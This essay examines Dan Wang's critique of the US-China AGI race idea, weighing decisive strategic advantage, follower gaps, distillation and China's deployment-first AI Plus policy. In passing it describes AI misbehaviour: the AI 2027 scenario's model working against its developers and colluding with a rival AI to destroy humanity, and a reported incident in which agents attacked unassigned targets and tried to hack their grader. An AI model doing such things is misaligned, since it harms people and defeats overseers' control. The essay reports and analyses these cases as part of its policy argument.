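# Dan Wang on the US-China AI race and Silicon Valley's focus on AGI

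## Who is Dan Wang, and what is the AGI race he questions?

Dan Wang studies China's technology industries as a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. His book *Breakneck* (2025) describes how China builds and the harm this has done to its people. He argues that Silicon Valley wrongly treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a race to superintelligence in which whoever gets there first wins permanently. China, he says, concentrates on using AI in factories, robots and the wider economy.

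Wang came to AI through his work on Chinese industry. According to the Hoover Institution's profile, *Dan Wang*, he studied philosophy at the University of Rochester and worked in Silicon Valley before joining Gavekal Dragonomics, a research firm that covers the Chinese economy. He was its technology analyst from 2017 to 2023 and lived in Hong Kong, Beijing and then Shanghai. He covered American technology restrictions, their effects on leading companies, and China's growing abilities in semiconductors, clean technology and advanced manufacturing. He then held a fellowship at Yale Law School's China centre and moved to Stanford in 2025.

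Many readers know Wang from his annual letters, long essays on his website about economics, politics, travel and a lot of food. His *2023 letter* opens with a walk through northern Thailand, then describes the young Chinese he met there, who had left home after the pandemic lockdowns. In the same letter, he wrote that China's leader, Xi Jinping, is "60 percent correct on all the problems he sees", but that his government's brute-force solutions reliably make things worse.

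That remark anticipates the central contrast in *Breakneck*, where Wang calls China an engineering state and the United States a lawyerly society. China builds power stations, railways and whole industries quickly, and its leaders have applied the same methods to people, as in the one-child policy and the zero-Covid lockdowns. Americans are quick to litigate and obstruct. Wang often cites California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008 and on which the state has made very little progress. He calls both national habits "pathologies", but he also argues in *America and China*, his November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, that lawyers give American entrepreneurs confidence that they can keep the value of what they invent.

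### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. People often conflate the two in conversation, but the distinction matters to the argument for racing, which depends on how quickly AGI might lead to superintelligence.

The third term is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a "level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Wang paraphrases this slightly more narrowly, as a technology sufficient for world domination. He mostly means an advantage held by the laboratory or state that owns the AI, whereas writers on AI risk often mean one held by an AI that has escaped its makers' control.

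### The argument for racing

When Wang returned to the Bay Area, conversations there kept turning to AI. At one party someone told him that nobody needed to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it, and at another he heard the same about climate change. He reports that San Francisco is the only place where people insist that Beijing wants Taiwan for its AI chips, even though Beijing had coveted the island for some seven decades before anyone was talking about AI. Wang writes in his *2025 letter* that these views made more sense to him once he had learned the term "decisive strategic advantage", and he then reconstructs the reasoning behind them.

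1. An AI system crosses some threshold of capability and begins to improve itself. Better AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. This is recursive self-improvement, and it might take the system from the threshold to superintelligence in weeks or even hours.
2. The owner of the superintelligence gains a lead that no rival can close. Wang gives two routes. The system might find cyberattacks that cripple the adversary's military command and control, or it might go on improving until its owner's science is out of reach.
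3. If an American laboratory gets there first, it might lock in another American century.
4. It therefore makes sense for the United States to throw almost everything into getting there, and to block China from doing the same. Chips are the obvious thing to withhold, because training and running AI takes enormous computing capacity, or "compute".
5. A chip embargo will stimulate Chinese companies to invent substitutes. That barely matters, since somebody will have won the contest in years, not decades.

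Wang's footnote on the speed in the first step cites a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who called the process "FOOM". Yudkowsky wrote that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the resulting system could quickly produce advances that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology. The passage Wang quotes is about speed and capability and doesn't mention states or China.

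Wang suggests that hope of a decisive strategic advantage helps explain the chip export controls, the US rules that have limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since 2022. This is a conjecture about motives. He says the controls were a sensible response if policymakers believed such an advantage was within reach.

The last step depends most on timing. Suppose export controls hold Chinese laboratories back for five years, and after fifteen years China has a complete chip industry of its own. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years will accept that bargain, but someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over half a century, as electricity did, has good reason to refuse it.

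### Who holds this view?

Wang quotes nobody who makes the whole argument, though its parts are easy to find. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made several of them in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2025. Amodei (2025) expected AI to become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history", and thought that by 2027 the leading laboratories' systems would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. He wrote that the incoming Trump administration could now secure a "historic advantage" for the United States and other free countries through faster development at home and strong export controls.

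His company has kept the same position. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing that December, asked senators to remember one point, that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, Anthropic warns that "only a limited period of time" remains to set the conditions of the competition.

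Politicians and investors have put it more bluntly. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites both that advertisement and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that a Chinese victory was "the single greatest risk of AI". In July 2025 the administration released an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, which rejects the idea of a race, the plan's premise was that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that by November 2026 the White House was calling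 the subject of its talks with Beijing "superintelligence".

So influential people believe that the stakes are enormous, that time is short and that the United States should deny China chips. These statements do not commit anyone to a takeoff lasting weeks or a lead that lasts forever. A "historic advantage" could fall well short of world domination. People who want to stay ahead can also worry about where AI is heading. Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei, points out in *The Race to What?* that a single 2026 essay by Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger and also warned that AI might escape human control. Only the forecasters fully work out a version with both the speed and the dominance.

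### *AI 2027* and Wang's reading of it

Wang calls *AI 2027* the most-read essay from Silicon Valley in 2025. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the material to make it engaging. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of the five co-authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

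OpenBrain plans to build AI that speeds up AI research. In the story, this makes progress on algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027, ten times by June and about fifty times by September, when a year's progress takes a week. China has roughly a tenth of the world's compute. It steals one generation of the American model and trails by about two months. American defence officials begin to ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". This closely resembles the cyber route in Wang's reconstruction.

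Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and from this point the scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and worry about DeepCent is a major reason. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the American and Chinese systems later strike a secret bargain at humanity's expense, and everyone dies. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control.

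Wang's summary leaves out the second ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues agree with the racers about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but in their scenario the race ends with no human winner in either country, and they say they think slowing down is the better choice.

He also gets a date wrong. He says superintelligence wakes up in 2027 and decides "a decade later" to annihilate humanity with biological weapons. In *AI 2027* the AI releases those weapons in mid-2030, about two and a half years after superintelligence arrives. The error may come from the closing passage, which looks ahead to 2035 and contains Wang's favourite detail, the bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". He describes them as humanity persisting in a genetically modified form. *AI 2027* is bleaker and counts stored genomes and brain scans as the only surviving artefacts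 of the earlier era.

Wang complains that *AI 2027* repeatedly puts important context in footnotes. He also cannot see why it has 2027 in the title when its authors' median forecast for superintelligence was later from the start.

The difference between a median and a mode answers the second question. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Her mode is the year she thinks most likely. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, has 2027 as her mode even if she thinks the event will probably come later. The authors say 2027 was their modal year at publication and their medians were somewhat later.

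There is some history in it as well. The AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo founded, has published the authors' past forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The median dates for AGI moved like this:

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
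| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began drafting, but it moved to 2028 shortly before they published. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that they kept the story's original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that the team saw about a four-in-five chance of events going more slowly.

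Wang is therefore right about the medians at publication, and a reader could understandably have taken the title for a central estimate. His point about footnotes is only partly fair. The introduction to the web version calls the story one of many possible futures, and a note in the main text says the leap from AI research engineer to superintelligence could happen up to about five times slower or faster. But the AI Futures Project concedes that it did not report the old medians very prominently, and in November 2025 the authors added a paragraph about them to the top of the web page.

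Wang also mentions that the authors' timelines had lengthened within six months of publication. This is correct, but they have since shortened again. In April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the project's next update.

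### Where Wang writes about AI

Wang's case about AI rests mainly on the letter and the November 2026 essay, with ideas carried over from two earlier works.

- **2025:** *Breakneck*, the source of the engineering state and the lawyerly society.
- **2025:** an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Arthur Kroeber, the founder of Dragonomics, on the "deep infrastructure" behind Chinese industry. It includes ports, railways, electrification, data networks and process knowledge, the know-how that workers and firms gain by making things.
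- **Turn of 2025–26:** the *2025 letter*, whose section "Hallucinating the end of history" contains the reconstruction above and his objections to it.
- **12 November 2026:** *America and China*, in which he rates America's chances higher than he used to.

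## Would reaching superintelligence first settle the contest?

Wang doubts that reaching superintelligence first would settle the contest. In his 2025 letter, he says that he is not a sceptic of AI, then writes, "I am a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage." He accepts that American laboratories may build something extraordinary, but disputes the next step in the argument for racing, that this would give them a lead no rival could close.

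One of Wang's objections is about China, and the others are about how people in San Francisco reason. His argument depends mostly on the one about China.

### Close followers and the atomic bomb

Wang writes that China is behind the United States on AI, "but not by years". The gap between their laboratories varies a little, and if an American company achieved superintelligence, Chinese laboratories could probably reproduce it soon afterward. Wang compares this with the atomic bomb, on which the United States could not keep its monopoly.

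The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. This history supports Wang's view because the American monopoly ended, and while it lasted it didn't give the United States control of the world, or even get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. But the people Wang is arguing with expect a system that does research, including designing better AI, which a bomb can't do. A few months' monopoly on such a system might be worth more than four years' monopoly on the bomb.

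Wang says a monopoly is doubtful unless the advantage is "decisive immediately". This is a large concession to the view that reaching superintelligence first would settle the contest, because those in the race expect roughly that kind of advantage.

People also take know-how with them when they move between countries. Wang recalls Qian Xuesen, a Caltech professor who built missile systems for Beijing after the United States deported him early in the Cold War. Many of today's AI researchers earned their degrees at Chinese universities, and some may go home. Few have so far. Wang cites a finding in a footnote that only 10 percent of top AI researchers left the United States between 2019 and 2025.

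In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, Wang also rejected the idea that the West invents and China merely scales up. He said that authoritarian states can do first-rate science if they fund it, as the Soviet Union did. His example of a lost lead was the solar panel, which Bell Labs invented in New Jersey in the 1950s. Chinese companies now control the industry, from the polysilicon to the factory equipment. The example shows that an inventor can lose an industry, but this loss took decades, so someone who expects superintelligence to settle the contest within a year can accept all of Wang's points without changing their mind.

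### How large is the gap?

In his November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Other estimates vary, partly because they measure different things.

Using general benchmark scores, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and found a larger gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published earlier in 2026, reported that the gap between U.S. and Chinese frontier models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its chip controls.

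So Wang is right that the lead is a matter of months, and his figure is at the high end. The cybersecurity figure probably matters most for an argument about world domination, since a cyberattack is the quickest way to turn a better model into power over an adversary.

These measurements show only how long a follower took to match models already in use. A laboratory that keeps its best system to itself has a longer lead than public comparisons show.

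### Could a follower copy a model that nobody released?

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, partly explains why China is close to the US in AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the usual method is to open accounts on a model such as GPT or Claude, send it enormous numbers of queries and collect the answers.

People disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, and both sides have an interest in their answer. Wang writes that distillation kept Chinese engineers close "for a while".

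Distillation requires a model's outputs, so if an American company trained a superintelligence and used it only in-house, a Chinese company would have nothing to distill. It could instead try to steal the model's trained parameters, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*, hire people who had worked on the system, or develop its own superintelligence, helped by knowing that it was possible. Theft would be fastest, but the company would still need enough compute to run the stolen model, and China is short of compute.

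This weakens the follower argument in the case that matters most. Chinese laboratories have kept up with products that American companies sell to the public, but that is poor evidence that they could match a system one company kept to itself. Secrecy would cost the company sales revenue, which pays for chips and researchers, but it might need to keep the secret for only half a year.

### How a short lead could become a large one

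The best reply to Wang is that recursive self-improvement increases how much research a laboratory can do in a month, so a short lead can become a large one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one when its AI becomes good enough to make research go ten times faster. Before the Chinese laboratory reaches the same point, the American one does work that would have taken five years at the old pace. At the fifty-fold speed that *AI 2027* imagines for September 2027, even DeepCent's two-month lag would amount to more than eight years of research at the old pace.

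But after six months the Chinese laboratory in the illustration crosses the same threshold and also goes ten times faster. The gap then stays at five years of research, and the Chinese laboratory still reaches every milestone six months after the American one. To settle the contest, the American laboratory would have about six months to use its five-year advantage in a way that stops the Chinese one from ever reaching the same point.

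The calculation changes if the leader and the follower move at different speeds. A follower with less compute might work at only five times the old pace, and would then fall behind by another five months of old-pace research every month. But if discoveries get harder as research advances, the leader slows down first and the follower gains on it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Whether reaching superintelligence first would settle the contest depends on what a government could do with a much better AI in a few months. A lot of military power has to come out of factories. Bauschard points out that to field AI-driven drones, even a country with a better model has to source the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. A superintelligence might design a superb drone in an afternoon, but getting it into production could still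 take a year.

Cyberattacks are the exception, because software needs no production line. Bauschard grants that one side would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack the other's weapons and infrastructure and the victim could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. To make that advantage permanent, the attacker would also have to be confident that it could neutralise a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate, without a rehearsal. That would be very hard to do in six months, though perhaps not for a system with five extra years of research behind it.

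If an American lead took months to become decisive, China would also have that time to react. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

Some other writers independently reach Wang's conclusion. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one country can break away only if a "defensible breakthrough" is possible. A self-improvement takeoff would qualify, but the article considers it unlikely that either country will gain a lead large enough for hegemony. The Asia Society article adds that AI models are quickly becoming commodities, noting that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. This is good evidence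 about today's market but much weaker evidence about a takeoff, which would by definition break the pattern.

### Has self-improvement started?

When Wang published his letter at the turn of 2026, recursive self-improvement was mostly a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His company, Anthropic, estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. These estimates were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

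By itself, the 26 percent figure implies only a modest speed-up. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumption, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work for a tenfold speed-up. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, and its share is rising quickly.

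So the process the racers' argument depends on has begun, and Wang has to account for it. So far the change has come over months rather than overnight, and people are still in charge of most of the work. The public gap with China has not obviously widened since the summer. Raschka's December estimate of three months is close to the Asia Society's earlier one, though the two may have measured the gap differently.

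### Pascal's wager and the next ten years

Wang also objects to the reasoning behind the San Francisco view, which he calls a Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that if belief in God offers an infinite reward, one should believe however small the chance that God exists, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. With AI, Wang writes, people are sure that the values are infinite but "we don't know in which direction". If infinite good has probability *p* and infinite harm has probability *q*, the expected value is *p* × ∞ − *q* × ∞, which is undefined, so no one can use it to decide whether to race or to stop.

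This criticism is fair to people who talk about both paradise and extinction. But the case for taking AI seriously doesn't depend on infinite stakes or tiny probabilities. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That number is open to dispute, but if it's anywhere near right, ordinary reasoning about risk is enough, as it would be for a bridge with a one-in-ten chance of collapse.

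The objection is stronger against the argument for racing. Wang complains that "we must sprint" towards a world after superintelligence without any real idea of what it will bring. If nobody knows whether that world would be good or terrible, we have a reason to find out before hurrying.

He also thinks the belief makes people obsessively short-term. They lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years because they expect superintelligence to have changed everything by then, and the only political questions they still care about are those that affect the speed of AI development. He is struck that effective altruists, who try to do good by careful calculation, used to insist on thinking about the very long run and now worry about the next year.

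Whether this is a mistake depends on the forecasts. If superintelligence is two years away, it would be odd to spend those years building high-speed rail. But Kokotajlo's January 2026 median forecast for AGI implied about an even chance that it would come after 2030 or never. Someone who shares that forecast still has good reason to take Wang's worry seriously and to care about power grids and schools in 2035.

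### San Francisco as a herd

Wang says San Francisco and Beijing are the two most insular cities he has lived in. In finance, he writes, someone always bets against the consensus, whereas technology companies and start-ups are "more herdlike" and chase one big technology at a time. He adds that venture capitalists dislike dissent and that people fall in line when the politics change, which he calls "soft Leninism".

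This is plausible as sociology, and it might explain how a belief about AI spread without much testing, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. An insular group can be right. Wang himself describes people on the east coast who insist to him that driverless cars can't work, while the cars are already driving around the Bay Area. The diagnosis does give outsiders a reason to discount the number of believers, since people who picked up an idea at the same parties didn't reach it independently.

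People in Silicon Valley have also split over what to do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said neither company was acting responsibly. His announcement drew 170 million views.

### "Win the AI future"

Wang prefers to say that the United States and China need to "win the AI future". He avoids "winning the AI race" because he sees no finishing line and no medal for whoever crosses it first. Winning the future includes building good reasoning models and also diffusion, the spread of the technology into everyday use across an economy. For America, he says, that means building more power capacity, reviving manufacturing and working out how companies and workers can use AI.

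This argument redefines victory more than it refutes those racing to superintelligence. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage will answer that whoever has it gets the future as well. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, one of the few direct responses to Wang's letter, recommends the letter and argues that whether AI is a race depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle, which is as much a political question as a technological one. A country that expects to live alongside its rival can accept coming second in some things.

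### What AI-focused commentators reply

The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed with Wang in person two months before the letter. In Conversations with Tyler's *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other* (2025), he said that America was "way ahead of China" in building AI infrastructure and that this was "the most important thing". Wang agreed that the construction was extremely impressive, then asked where the electricity would come from. He also wondered whether AI would be "almost essentially the final technology". Cowen replied that he hadn't claimed that and that "we need plenty more technology". Cowen thinks more highly of the American lead than Wang did then, but he wasn't arguing that it would give America a decisive strategic advantage.

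Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz and the *AI 2027* team, including Scott Alexander, do not appear to have answered Wang's letter directly. They wrote about the subject for other reasons.

Amodei disagrees most with Wang about what a lead is worth. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that if China led, projects associated with the Communist Party would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that could turn a short lead into a decisive one. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models' capabilities. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing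 to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

The *AI 2027* team agrees with Wang that the lead is short but draws a very different lesson from it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with Beijing. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", so he clearly thinks losing would matter.

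In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This complaint is about safety and doesn't address Wang's point about followers. Alexander's closest thing to a reply is the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### Losing control without anyone winning

Much of this disagreement is about whether people can control the technology, which is a separate matter from who gets it first. An AI system could do terrible harm without giving any country a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve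 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

A Chinese laboratory six months behind would not protect against this, and the same thing could happen there. If Wang is right about close followers, the safety problem gets harder, because no company or country can gain much time by slowing down alone.

Wang says little about this risk. In the letter he allows that anyone who believes in AI's potential might worry about the "corgi-fication of humanity", then moves on to semiconductors. He doesn't estimate how likely the danger is or argue that it is unreal. In the November essay he treats it mainly as a problem of public opinion, saying that the laboratories have frightened Americans with talk of lost jobs and possibly many deaths, while Beijing has avoided such talk. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the warnings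 are correct.

Wang spoke about expert warnings more generally with Hsu on Manifold, using climate change as his example. Scientists can establish that the planet is warming, he said, but that doesn't determine what to do about it. During the pandemic, Chinese leaders followed the science to its logical conclusion and locked up a city of about 25 million people. Wang wants economists, lawyers and humanists to share such decisions with scientists. By that reasoning, Hubinger's 10 percent would be a very good reason to debate a pause, but it wouldn't settle whether to have one.

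## Is China putting deployment ahead of AGI, and does that help it?

If reaching superintelligence first might not settle the contest, what each country does with AI in the meantime matters a lot. In his 2025 letter, Wang says that Chinese founders mostly talk about AI as a technology "to be harnessed", and seldom as a fickle power that might threaten everyone. He writes that Chinese companies have been more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. Beijing has also set targets for using AI across society. Wang would take these targets "seriously and not literally", as he does Beijing's planning announcements in general.

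Wang credits American laboratories with building data centres, but he thinks they have no serious plan for spreading AI through society, which will require extensive regulatory and legal reform. In medicine, for example, states license doctors and somebody has to be liable for a wrong diagnosis, so a better model alone doesn't get AI into hospitals. He suggests the laboratories could learn something from central planners.

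He also expects the two economies to use AI for different things. Americans mostly work in services and may use it to produce "more powerpoints and lawsuits", while China could make more electronics, drones and munitions.

### What AI Plus asks for

China's main policy for spreading AI is AI Plus, as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the guiding document in August 2025. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), the document contains six "key actions" and eight "major support measures", while the US government has published no formal plan for its digital economy as a whole.

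According to Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026), Professor Gong Ke said at Davos in January 2026 that the plan aims for AI agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030, and that it emphasises adoption over AGI. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* similarly concludes from the same panel that China wants to turn AI into infrastructure, like electricity or water.

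This fits Wang's description well, but a penetration rate depends heavily on what officials count. By early 2025, Chinese companies were adding the AI model DeepSeek to products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners. Adding a chatbot to an air conditioner might help meet a target without making anyone more productive. Wang's advice therefore seems right. Although the targets are good evidence of where officials will push, they are weak evidence of how much useful work AI will be doing in 2027.

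They also don't establish that China is ahead. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion, despite Beijing's emphasis on it and the praise it has received. In his November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, Wang himself sees "tremendous energy" among American businesses looking for new ways to apply AI. Companies can spread a technology without a national plan, as they did with the personal computer.

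### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The debate is useful because the two characters often interpret the same evidence differently.

In spring 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the "development of artificial general intelligence". The Believer sees this as a serious long-term ambition. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the party's newspaper soon explained it as AI that can do multiple tasks. When the industry ministry later funded "AGI" projects, it envisaged data centres with just 1,024 AI chips and put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse. The Believer's best answer is a February 2025 article by Gao Wen, a scientist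 who once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

They also disagree about money. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three. The Skeptic points out that the bank's money would also go to robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that Alibaba's promise is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

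The Believer and the Skeptic disagree about why nobody in China had built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The Believer blames American export controls. The Skeptic says China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, often underused clusters, because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together. This is probably the most important disagreement in the dialogue. If the Believer is right, China's modest spending on AGI reflects a shortage that could end, whereas the Skeptic's account implies that more chips would mostly mean more applications.

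The Believer has a stronger case on China's AI laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's ultimate goal. The Skeptic could cite the head of Baidu, who thought AGI was still far away, and the low valuations of Chinese start-ups.

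ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case overall, especially about the government, which had no central AGI project. It also said that "China" was too broad a word to cover both founders who dream of AGI and officials who want practical results. Wang's letter, published months later, describes the officials better than it describes the founders. A founder can aim for AGI and still think of it as a tool, so Wang may be right about how founders talk. But his claim that Chinese companies would rather build robots than superintelligence doesn't fit several of the country's leading laboratories.

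### What changed in 2026?

Chinese officials still don't seem to be aiming for AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He had earlier noted in his newsletter, High Capacity, that AI Plus makes no direct reference to AGI and that Xi didn't mention it at a special Politburo study session on AI in 2025, though Xi called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new scientific and industrial revolution.

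AI does seem to have become a higher priority for China's leaders. ChinaTalk had described it as one priority among many, but in September 2026 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it "far and away the technology they care the most about". Sheehan was one of a dozen experts the journalist Derek Thompson consulted. He also told Thompson that Americans see every development in AI in relation to AGI, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind (Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*).

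*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI strategy Xi has put forward as open. That makes sense for a government that wants the world to use Chinese models, but it would be an odd choice for one that hoped to keep a decisive advantage to itself.

The evidence on Chinese laboratories, however, suggests that they are pursuing AGI. In January, some of the best-known people in Chinese AI met at a summit called AGI-Next. The speakers included Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, which had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, 2026). Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May showed that Liang was devoted to building AGI. Since Liang had already said so in public, the leak mainly suggests that he means it.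 Thompson adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more about "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, described himself to Thompson as an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms took AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He said the firms see themselves as fast followers who can reuse American laboratories' work on alignment and security.

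If Chorzempa is right, putting deployment first and pursuing AGI are compatible. American companies pay for the discoveries, Chinese laboratories reproduce them, and the state concentrates on getting them used. This saves China a lot of money as long as its laboratories can keep reproducing American discoveries. They might not be able to if an American company did not release its best model.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab recommends asking what people mean by AGI, and whom they mean by China, before asking how seriously China takes AGI. Qian also describes a new "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by calling itself "all about bubbles".

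### Could robots be a route to AGI?

Embodied AI, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines, complicates the contrast between deployment and AGI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Washington and most of Silicon Valley are concentrating on larger language models, while Beijing is betting that dominance in AI will come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. Beijing hopes to combine China's strengths in AI software and robot hardware, and leading Chinese companies have already demonstrated useful industrial applications.

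Some Chinese researchers go further and think this is the better way to reach general intelligence. A language model learns mainly from text, which contains little about how hard to grip an egg, while a robot can produce that information by trying, failing and trying again. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging through contact with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion driven by software alone.

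She suspects that each side's vision follows from what it already has. The United States has plenty of chips, and China has a deep supply chain for robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), another piece by Chan, similarly attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both Beijing's policy and constraints on the industry. So a shortage of chips may partly explain why China appears to prefer deployment.

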